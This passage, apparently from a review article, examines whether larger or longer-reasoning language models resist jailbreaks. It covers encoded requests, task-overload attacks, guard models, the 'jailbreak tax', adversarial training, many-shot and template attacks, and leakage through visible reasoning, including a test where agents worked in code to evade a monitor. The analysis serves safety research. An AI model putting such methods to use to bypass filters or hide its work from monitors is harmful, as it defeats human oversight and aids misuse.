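The success rates in the table don't support Huang and colleagues' general conclusion that their attack is "stronger with scale". Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate on HarmBench, but Claude 3 Opus had a lower rate than Claude 3 Haiku, a much smaller and less capable model, with the same number of attempts. GPT-4o was less vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini even though it faced slightly more attempts.

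These HarmBench gaps are small, and with 320 requests, differences of four or five points could easily be chance. The one large gap within a family goes against the claim: on AdvBench, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and 66% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini faced 47 attempts and GPT-4o only 39, but the researchers set these limits where further attempts had stopped helping much, so eight more would probably not have closed the 22-point gap.

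The claim rests mainly on a smaller test, which used 35 HarmBench requests and six attempts at each. The researchers plotted the attack's success rate for codes of varying difficulty against the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, taken in the same code. In each family, the more capable model appeared to have the higher peak. But with 35 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the full benchmark reversed the order of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini models, the attack kept improving as the code got easier, so there was no peak.

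In the same plot, the stronger model in a family also scored higher on the exam at the difficulty where the attack worked best. If exam scores indicate how good the harmful answers would be, an attacker gets more from each successful attack on a stronger model, whether or not attacks succeed more often.

Among the Claude models, the older encodings succeeded 40% of the time on Haiku but 21% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the invented codes kept working, a contrast Huang and colleagues don't dwell on. Anthropic may have taught its later models to refuse requests in familiar encodings without teaching them to refuse such requests in any form, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. The OpenAI models don't fit this pattern, since the older encodings worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini.

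### Overload or unfamiliarity

Huang and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call computational overload. A model answering in code has to translate the request, work out an answer, translate it back and judge whether the request is harmful, all at once. If the translation is hard enough, the model does the other tasks worse, including judging harm. As evidence, they found that MMLU scores fell steadily as the code became harder. On this account, the attack would work even if safety training had covered coded requests, because the model would have too little capacity left to apply that training.

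"Overload" is partly a metaphor. A standard transformer performs about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, whether the task is easy or hard, so a difficult code doesn't use up a reserve of computation needed for safety. Several tasks can still compete for the limited number of processing steps before the next token.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested a related idea without encoding the harmful request. They gave the model a tedious lookup task to do first. Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the attack generally needed a heavier load on larger models. It reached a 100% success rate on the 3-billion-parameter model with half the load that worked best on the 32-billion-parameter one. A larger model's resistance therefore gives little protection against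 an attacker who can increase the load.

On Llama-3-8B, the lookup task barely affected answers to harmless requests, and performance sometimes improved. A general loss of ability would have damaged those answers too, so safety behavior seems to have been more fragile than the ability to answer, as the overload account requires. However, the finding fits mismatched generalization equally well, because safety training probably did not include requests that follow a long lookup task.

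Llama-2-7B is a problem for the overload account. It was older and about as small as the other models in the main test, so it should have been easy to overload, but the attack succeeded only 0% to 6% of the time, depending on the requests and the judge. The rate for Llama-3-8B was 64% or 77% on one of the same sets of requests. Dong and colleagues attribute Llama 2's resistance to strong safety training. If they are right, the amount of spare capacity matters less than what the model has learned to do with it.

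A cleaner test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in many invented codes and then try new codes of the same difficulty. The refusals should carry over if the problem is unfamiliarity, but the training should help much less if the model is overloaded.

Some attacks need a capable target even though they don't encode the request. Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025), in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, hid each request behind a harmless question on the opposite theme, so that the model had to reach the harmful content by contrast. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of five families on three sets of 50 requests. On average, the larger models were more vulnerable by about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on the three sets. With only 50 requests per set, a gap of that size is weak evidence about any one pair of models. The shared direction across families is better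 evidence, although one "family" compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, which differ in much more than size.

Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models' better reasoning and closer attention to instructions. The same abilities also helped the defence. When they told GPT-4o to break each request into parts and identify its intent before answering, the attack's success rate fell from 58–86% to zero on all three sets. GPT-4o could already recognise these requests as harmful but had not done so unprompted.

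### Filters as capable as the model

If attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, a simpler safety mechanism will miss some attacks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Suppose a small filter reads every request before the main model does. If the main model can decode a message and the filter cannot, an attacker can get past the filter by writing in that code. Human reviewers without help have the same difficulty. The argument implies that safety will cost more as models improve, because last year's small filter may be unable to interpret requests that this year's model can.

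Huang and colleagues tested the argument on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added a second model as a guard to check both the request and the answer, and tried three models in this role. Without a guard, six attempts at each HarmBench request gave a success rate of 73.8%. They also sent 100 harmless requests through the same system to see how many the guard would wrongly block.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
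|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

The weaker guards failed in opposite ways. GPT-4o-mini let most attacks through, and Haiku blocked almost everything. The Sonnet guard, which matched the target in capability, stopped scarcely more attacks than GPT-4o-mini, at triple the cost of running the model alone. Matching the target's capability may be necessary, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt suggest, but in this test it was far from sufficient. The Sonnet guard could read the code, since Sonnet itself was answering in it. Apparently it either had not learned to flag harmful content written in the code or had as much trouble as the target translating and judging at once.

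Haiku's result may also be less bad than it looks. Huang and colleagues count it as overcaution, but the harmless requests were also in the invented code, and few people write to a chatbot that way. A guard that blocks any text it cannot interpret might stop this attack with little effect on ordinary users, provided it does not also block rare languages, program code or data files.

Attackers could respond by making coded requests look like ordinary ones, and a theoretical result suggests that this could sometimes work. Ball (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proves that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Ball concludes that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety and that the model's own judgment has to be part of the defence. The proof shows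 that such models exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. A filter can also be worth having if it stops most attacks but misses a few.

### The jailbreak tax

So far, a jailbreak has counted as successful if the model answered. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did not grade the accuracy of the harmful answers they obtained, though they remark that many seemed informative. Answer quality is hard to measure with real harmful requests. Checking whether weapon instructions would work takes an expert, and there is usually no version of the model without safety training to compare against.

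Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They used system prompts to tell some models not to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, for example by changing fruit to bombs. Claude refused 93% of these. To check that the rewording had not made the problems confusing, they kept only those that Claude could solve when they were reworded in an equally odd but harmless way, such as with unicorns.

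They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the same model before it had learned to refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

tax = (base accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / base accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answered, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. On the same set, the rewording attack PAIR had a tax of up to 91%, and only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right.

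Other attacks reduced accuracy far less, and the size of the loss had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded. On the sinister problems, PAIR and a related method got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. Many-shot attacks largely preserved accuracy, possibly because they leave the final question in plain words, so an attacker who succeeds with one gets close to the model's full ability. On the biology questions, however, they succeeded less than 20% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B with its standing instruction to refuse.

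Nikolić and colleagues found that more capable models coped no better with distorted prompts, although the team had expected that they might. For most attacks, the jailbreak tax was similarly high across Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. It also didn't rise consistently with the difficulty of the mathematics.

### How much skill newer models keep

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The four researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mostly in biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used some form of code. Many came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards, including outside testers paid to find weaknesses. For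 each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort, relative to each model's normal accuracy. The published accuracies imply average losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, and between 11% and 12% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking. The table compares the models with the largest and smallest losses. Each pair of figures gives accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across all 28 jailbreaks.

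| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (hazardous biology) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
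| CloningScenarios (genetic engineering) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of what Opus still lost. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%. The benchmark's normal scores are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has only 33 questions, each worth about three points. Extra thinking raised Opus's normal score there from 76% to 97%, but raised its average score under jailbreaks only from 63% to 73%, about half as much.

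More capable models kept more of their skill partly because they could read the codes. In a sample of answers from three of the models, decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79), and Opus 4.5 decoded several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks without codes reduced Haiku's skill considerably but the larger models' very little. The ability to read codes made GPT-4 vulnerable to encoded requests in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read them, and it also makes the answers more useful.

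The tax was usually higher for attacks that added more text to the prompt, and it was higher on questions that required more reasoning than on recall questions. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helped most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because there are only five benchmarks and they differ in other ways.

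The later study may disagree with Nikolić and colleagues because it tested a different range of models. On the hazardous-biology questions, the largest Llama scored 82.8% without a jailbreak, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude in the later study, scored 82.2%. The two studies asked the questions differently, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking may start to shrink only at about the capability of the largest Llama. The attacks also differed. Those that reduced Llama's accuracy most used a second model to rewrite the prompt for each question, while the later study inserted each question into a fixed template.

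The two teams also measured slightly different things. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question in a benchmark, so a refusal counted as a wrong answer. If a strange-looking prompt made any of the Claude models refuse harmless questions, the measured tax could overstate how much ability that model lost.

### Skill kept is not success

These results do not show that capable models are easier to jailbreak, because the questions were harmless and there was normally no refusal to overcome. Zhu and colleagues also state that most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current safeguards. With a loss of 7.7%, however, an attacker who did get through would still have most of the model's ability.

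How often an attacker gets a correct answer depends on both quantities:

correct answers = success rate × base accuracy × (1 − tax)

If an attack got past Haiku 4.5's refusals 40% of the time (an invented figure), about 16% of requests would get a correct answer, because the jailbroken model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond is 39.1%. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking has a jailbroken accuracy of 87.3%, so an attack on it would need to succeed only about 18% of the time to get as many correct answers. By this measure, a new model that halves the success rate of attacks may be no less dangerous than the old one. The attacker's gain may be larger than this comparison shows if the questions that only the stronger model can answer are the ones that matter.

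Difficult jailbreaks don't always make a model much less capable. Zhu and colleagues found that one automated method usually evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, with almost no loss of skill. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's skill when arguing that it is safe to release.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training 30 biology research tasks that required searches and help from other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. In the attacks that used codes, the researchers told the agents to keep working in code so that a monitor would not see plain text. The agents did so in only 28% to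 77% of their turns on average, depending on the code. An attacker who needed every step hidden might therefore lose more than 40%, though a better-designed attack might reduce the loss.

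## Model size, safety training and reasoning time as protection

Encoded requests exploit a model's ability to decode them, but more capable models might also recognise attacks better or learn more from safety training. The evidence suggests that larger models do benefit more from safety training, and that longer reasoning often makes attacks fail. Size alone does not reliably protect a model, and the protection depends heavily on the attack.

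### An early test with human attackers

In 2022, before anyone had described many-shot attacks, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. These crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

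- A plain language model, which learned the assistant's role from one example conversation.
- The same model with 14 example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- A "rejection sampling" version, which wrote 16 answers and kept the ones that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- A version that reinforcement learning had trained to get high ratings from the scoring model.

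The researchers recorded the scoring model's worst rating for each conversation. By this measure, the reinforcement-learning version became clearly harder to attack as it grew, while the other three versions stayed about the same. But the attackers also rated their own success, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The favorable result comes from the scoring model, which is the less independent measure because reinforcement learning had trained the tested model to score well on it. A larger version might have learned to get higher scores without human raters finding it correspondingly safer. However, the human ratings were noisy. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and with the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

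The models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at the smaller sizes, and those trained with reinforcement learning were as hard to attack at 52 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues thought that rejection sampling often worked by making answers evasive. The team had earlier found that the 14 good examples reduced toxic output on a fixed set of prompts, but the examples made no discernible difference here, evidently because people who could adapt their approach were a harder test.

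### Size without safety training

Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range, with ten Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same text in the same way, which largely separates the effect of size from that of training.

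Most of the tests used classification, where the model chooses between two answers:

- Spam: whether an email is spam.
- IMDB: whether a film review is positive.
- Helpful and Harmless: which of two conversations shows the more helpful, or more harmless, assistant.
- PasswordMatch: whether two passwords are identical.
- WordLength: which of two words is longer.

Even a tiny model can do most of these tasks, and it is clear whether an attack worked. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so they did not count a model's inability to do a task as vulnerability. For the one generative task, they gave chat versions of Qwen2.5 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which also supplies the judge described earlier. GPT-4o judged the answers.

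All three attacks insert a short string of text into the input, usually at the end. One tries random strings until one works or it runs out of attempts. Another, BEAST, builds the string piece by piece and keeps the most promising versions. The strongest, GCG, requires access to the model's weights because it uses gradients, which measure how changes to the input would affect the model's output. These strings contain no examples of compliance, so the results are only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks.

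Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On WordLength, size appeared to make no difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, larger models seemed somewhat more resistant on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and the effect on Helpful was unclear.

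The result was much clearer for the chat models, with each larger Qwen2.5 model resisting the attack on StrongREJECT better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. That is plausible, but the chat models also faced a different task, and outsiders don't know whether every size received the same safety training. The smallest chat model refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Counting only the requests each model refused before the attack makes the comparison fairer, but the refusals of a model that refuses about half the time may also be easier to overcome.

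### More effort from the attacker

A fixed attack gives only a snapshot, because the attacker can always spend more. Howe and colleagues therefore measured how success grew with the computation behind the attack. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's computation, they fitted

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

or, equivalently,

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ·κᵃ

The left side of the second equation is the odds of success. The exponent a describes how quickly extra computation improves those odds, and b sets their starting level. If a were 0.5, for example, quadrupling the computation would double the odds, raising a success rate of 1% to about 2%, or 50% to about 67%.

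Attack success rose smoothly with computation at every model size, so no model had a point beyond which more effort stopped helping. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, so the attacker gained less from each increase in effort, but BEAST improved faster against larger models on Spam, as did the random attack on WordLength.

This comparison depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Each step of an attack runs the target model, which takes more computation when the model is larger. Howe and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the target. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the computation for pretraining and for each attack step both grow in proportion to model size. For that family, the corrected measure is therefore proportional to the number of steps. Attacks on larger Pythia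 models needed more steps, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers.

### Adversarial training

Developers rarely release a chatbot without safety training, so a more realistic question is whether larger models gain more from it. Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks to teach it to resist them. In each round, they attacked the current version of the classifier, added 200 of the attacked inputs to a growing pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples from the pool and ordinary data.

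This worked at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, so the larger models still used more computation in total. Large models that started with an advantage kept it, but the advantage did not grow during training because small models improved at a similar rate.

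Arora and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their tiny transformers, where larger models needed more fine-tuning before one source of text became dominant. But Howe and colleagues trained a classifier to give the right answer despite an attack, while the transformers had to change the probability they assigned to each source. If a many-shot attack works by shifting such probabilities, the classifier result may be too optimistic.

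Training on one attack also has to protect against others. The effect of size on this transfer depended on what changed:

| Trained against | Tested against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | All sizes became more resistant |
| Random strings | GCG | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string near the end | Larger models kept most of their resistance, and some small ones stopped improving |
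| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No size resisted reliably |

Larger models therefore coped better with a modest change in the attack, but none coped when the string was moved from the end of the input to the start. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it was expensive. Even so, the result is a warning about safety training in general, since moving the same kind of string is a small change compared with inventing a new kind of jailbreak.

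### Whether defence can outspend attack

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending. For each Pythia model, they worked out how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie roughly along straight lines, which correspond to

A = k·Dˢ

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training, A is what the attacker needs for one input, and k and s are constants for each model. If s is 1, doubling the defender's spending also doubles the attacker's. The measured slopes were all below 1, so the attacker could keep up by increasing spending more slowly than the defender. With an invented slope of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in defence forces only a tenfold increase in attack. The slopes were worse still for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

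On larger models, however, the whole line shifted in the defender's favor. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continued, attacks on sufficiently large models would eventually require more compute than the defense. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, which comes from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters and covers few combinations of task and attack.

A slope below 1 is also less discouraging than it sounds, because the developer does adversarial training once to protect every copy of the model, while the attacker's figure is for a single input. But an attacker doesn't have to repeat that effort if they find a string that works on many inputs or need only one harmful answer.

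### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Model size protects less against attacks that need less computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 200 HarmBench requests, allowing up to ten steps per request. They used GCG, the rewording attack PAIR, and a set of ready-made templates, including role-play and encoding. The table shows the success rate within ten steps, then the computation, in trillions of operations, at which the attack first succeeded on half the requests.

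| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Computation for 50% success, 0.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 81% | 73% | 20 to 400 |
| PAIR | 99% | 97% | 97% | 15.5 to 38.9 |
| Templates | 99% | 98% | 94% | 8.2 to 22.8 |

The largest model resisted GCG noticeably better than the smallest, but was hardly better at resisting the other two attacks. An attacker facing the largest model would choose templates, which need less compute, succeed more often and don't require access to the weights.

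The last column seems to show a large benefit from size, since the cost of GCG rises twentyfold. Much of that rise is just the price of running a larger model. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost of processing a text as

C ≈ 2·N·L

where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. If the attack needed exactly the same number of steps on both, its cost would still rise by up to 15 times, which leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for greater resistance. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, because each step also includes a judge whose cost does not depend on the target's size.

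Counting compute this way also exaggerates the contrast between the attacks. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so its compute closely tracks the target's size. A template attack runs the target once, and much of its compute goes to the judge. As the target grows, the compute for templates would therefore rise much less than for GCG, even if size protected equally well against both. The success rates are better evidence that the protection is unequal.

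### Training can outweigh size

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared versions of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, which its developers released at each stage of training. After pretraining, the model learned from example dialogues, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows success rates within ten steps on HarmBench.

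| Version of Tulu 3 (8B) | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After example dialogues | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After pairs of answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was safest after the first training stage and lost much of that protection in later stages. The last stage alone raised the success rate of jailbreak templates by 23 points. By comparison, increasing the size of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered it by 5 points. The later stages were meant mainly to make the model more useful, and Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers can weaken its refusals.

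Safety training also had uneven effects. PAIR succeeded 75% of the time against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. The success rate of template attacks was about the same, at 83% compared with 86%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the extra training data, which contained attacks in ordinary language but nothing like the odd strings that GCG produces.

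A broader comparison found no steady relation between model size and attack success. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 46 models from 13 families. A language model wrote the first version of each attack, and a gradient-based search then improved it. In the families where the study compared sizes, success rose with size and then fell. The most vulnerable models had 14 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 and 12 billion in Gemma.

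A possible reason is that small models don't understand complicated attacks, while the largest understand them well enough to detect the harmful intent. The researchers suggest that capacity may affect how a model interprets an attack, but they did not test this and warn against inferring a threshold from the peaks. They built their attack writer from Qwen2.5-14B, so its attacks may have suited that model unusually well, but that would not explain the peak in the Gemma family.

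Success rates varied widely among models of similar size. Across 11 models with roughly 6 to 9 billion parameters, the stronger version of the attack succeeded 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-9B was more vulnerable than its older Qwen2.5-7B, with a rate of 72% compared with 58%.

### Correlations across many models

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generally more capable models also do better on safety tests, rather than studying individual attacks. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, combining its results on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used the weighted sum that best separates the models, which captured about 71% of the variation in their results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and measured how closely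 the rankings agreed. They repeated the comparison using estimates of training computation in place of the capability score.

Many benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety or alignment mostly track capability. MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 79% with capability and 80% with training computation. A developer could improve such a score just by training a bigger model and then describe the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

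On jailbreak benchmarks, however, Ren and colleagues found that models pretrained with more computation tended to be less resistant, as Zaremba and colleagues note. Greater scale therefore did not automatically make the models of that time harder to jailbreak.

The negative correlation does not show that more computation made the models easier to attack, because the models came from different developers whose safety training varied widely. Llama-2 7B, for instance, had a low capability score in this study but almost completely resisted the overload attack described earlier. A few cautious older models and a few permissive newer ones would be enough to reverse the correlation. The result is also weak evidence about current models, which came out after developers had spent years training against jailbreaks.

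### Longer reasoning

Developers can also use computation for safety by giving a reasoning model more time to reason instead of making it larger. In the tests mentioned earlier, which included many-shot attacks, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI did this with o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model on the attacks.

In most of these tests, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker filled the passage with examples of wrong answers to get the model either to answer 42 to every question, to add 1 to the right answer or to multiply it by 7. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the model spent more time reasoning.

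With the multiplication pattern, the attack's success rate first rose with reasoning time and then fell. With very little reasoning, the model apparently could not work out the answer the attacker wanted. A little more allowed it to follow the pattern, and still more allowed it to ignore the passage, as it was supposed to. Encoded requests showed a similar rise and fall from weaker to stronger models, but here it occurred within one model.

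These tests are easier for the defender than an ordinary many-shot jailbreak because the prompt states the rule the model should follow, and anyone can check whether it did. In a jailbreak, the model has to apply rules it learned in training to a request that may be borderline. Zaremba and colleagues also tested many-shot prompts that ended in harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, which left little room for longer reasoning to help. When they rephrased the requests as questions about the past, the success rate reached 25% in some conditions, and longer reasoning did not clearly lower it.

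The researchers read some of the answers judged harmful and concluded that many were not really violations. One described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past and contained nothing illegal. The flat result may therefore partly reflect a judge that was too strict. That explanation comes from the company that built the models. Even if it is correct, it leaves open whether reasoning helps, because the test did not separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

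### Human attackers against longer reasoning

Other tests with harmful requests were more encouraging. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of answers to each request. This average improved almost steadily as reasoning time increased.

The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. For each level, the attackers had to find 20 prompts that worked. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels.

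| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Breaking the model took about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, and prompts found elsewhere worked about half as often. Most of that drop in success came by the third level. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences between the middle levels are weak evidence. People still broke the model at every level, so more reasoning made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

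### When more thinking does not help

According to Zaremba and colleagues, reasoning can protect a model only if the model can tell instructions from other text and knows a suitable rule. Longer reasoning helps only with applying that rule to an unfamiliar case. If the rule is vague or has a loophole, an attacker can exploit it however long the model reasons.

An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. When the researchers added text to a 64-shot prompt to discourage the model from thinking for long, the many-shot attack became more effective, especially against o1-mini, the smaller of the two models. A developer could flag unusually short reasoning.

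At every setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops, and some attacks made it spend time on irrelevant work. This fits the finding in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that an internal refusal signal weakened as reasoning grew longer. But difficult attacks may cause both the long reasoning and the failure. Extra time seems to help when the model uses it to consider the rules, but a count of reasoning tokens doesn't measure whether it does.

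Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, extended the tests to 12 open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. (This is a different Wu from the one behind *JailBound*.) They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it short or prompting the model to continue. The benefit again depended on the task:

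- In prompt injection, where a document contains instructions that the model should ignore, QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 35% to 75%.
- In attempts to extract a secret from the prompt, the same model's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%.
- On harmful requests, results barely changed. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

In the first two tasks, the prompt told the model what not to do. The harmful requests came without such a rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of these requests limits how much reasoning can help. If so, longer reasoning would help least on the task most like a many-shot jailbreak, although the study did not test one.

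*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes more generally that reasoning adds more protection when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this account, adversarial training makes more of the input familiar, so the model can apply its instructions to the attack, while a less robust model gains little from thinking longer. In the paper's experiments, less robust models also began to benefit under weaker attacks, which kept the inputs closer to familiar data. Reasoning time would then multiply the effect of earlier training but could not replace it. Many-shot prompts would be a good test, because each shot is ordinary text but a conversation with hundreds of harmful answers is unlike most training data.

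### Reasoning that the attacker can see

All these benefits depend on the assumption that only the final answer matters. Some developers show users the model's reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. In these cases, a model might refuse in its final answer but still reveal the harmful information in its reasoning.

Wu and colleagues explain the risk with a simple bound. If each token of reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, given everything before it, the probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

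1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is one in 10,000, a value chosen for illustration, the probability is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is strong, since a model that has decided to refuse may write thousands more tokens without revealing anything. But measured risk also rose with reasoning length. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer. One 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%.

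The smaller drop is probably more serious. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change what the model ends up doing, so it may not matter if the model mentions the planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it. But someone who asks for dangerous instructions can use them wherever they appear.

Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not remove it. Attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues also showed in a small experiment that models using tools while they reason can cause harm before they reach a final answer. Longer reasoning gives such a model more chances to notice an attack, but also more chances to carry out the attacker's instructions.

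## How success depends on the attacker's ability and number of attempts

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. In a rewording attack such as PAIR, a weak attacker model may fail against a target that a stronger one would quickly break. A developer who tests this year's model with last year's attacker may therefore overestimate its safety. The number of attempts also matters, because a request that fails once may succeed on the hundredth attempt.

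### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker and the target. The study's 2026 revision covers more than 600 pairs of models and four attacks in which one model tries to persuade another to answer a harmful request. The researchers used the first 50 HarmBench requests and kept the best result from up to 25 attempts at each. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

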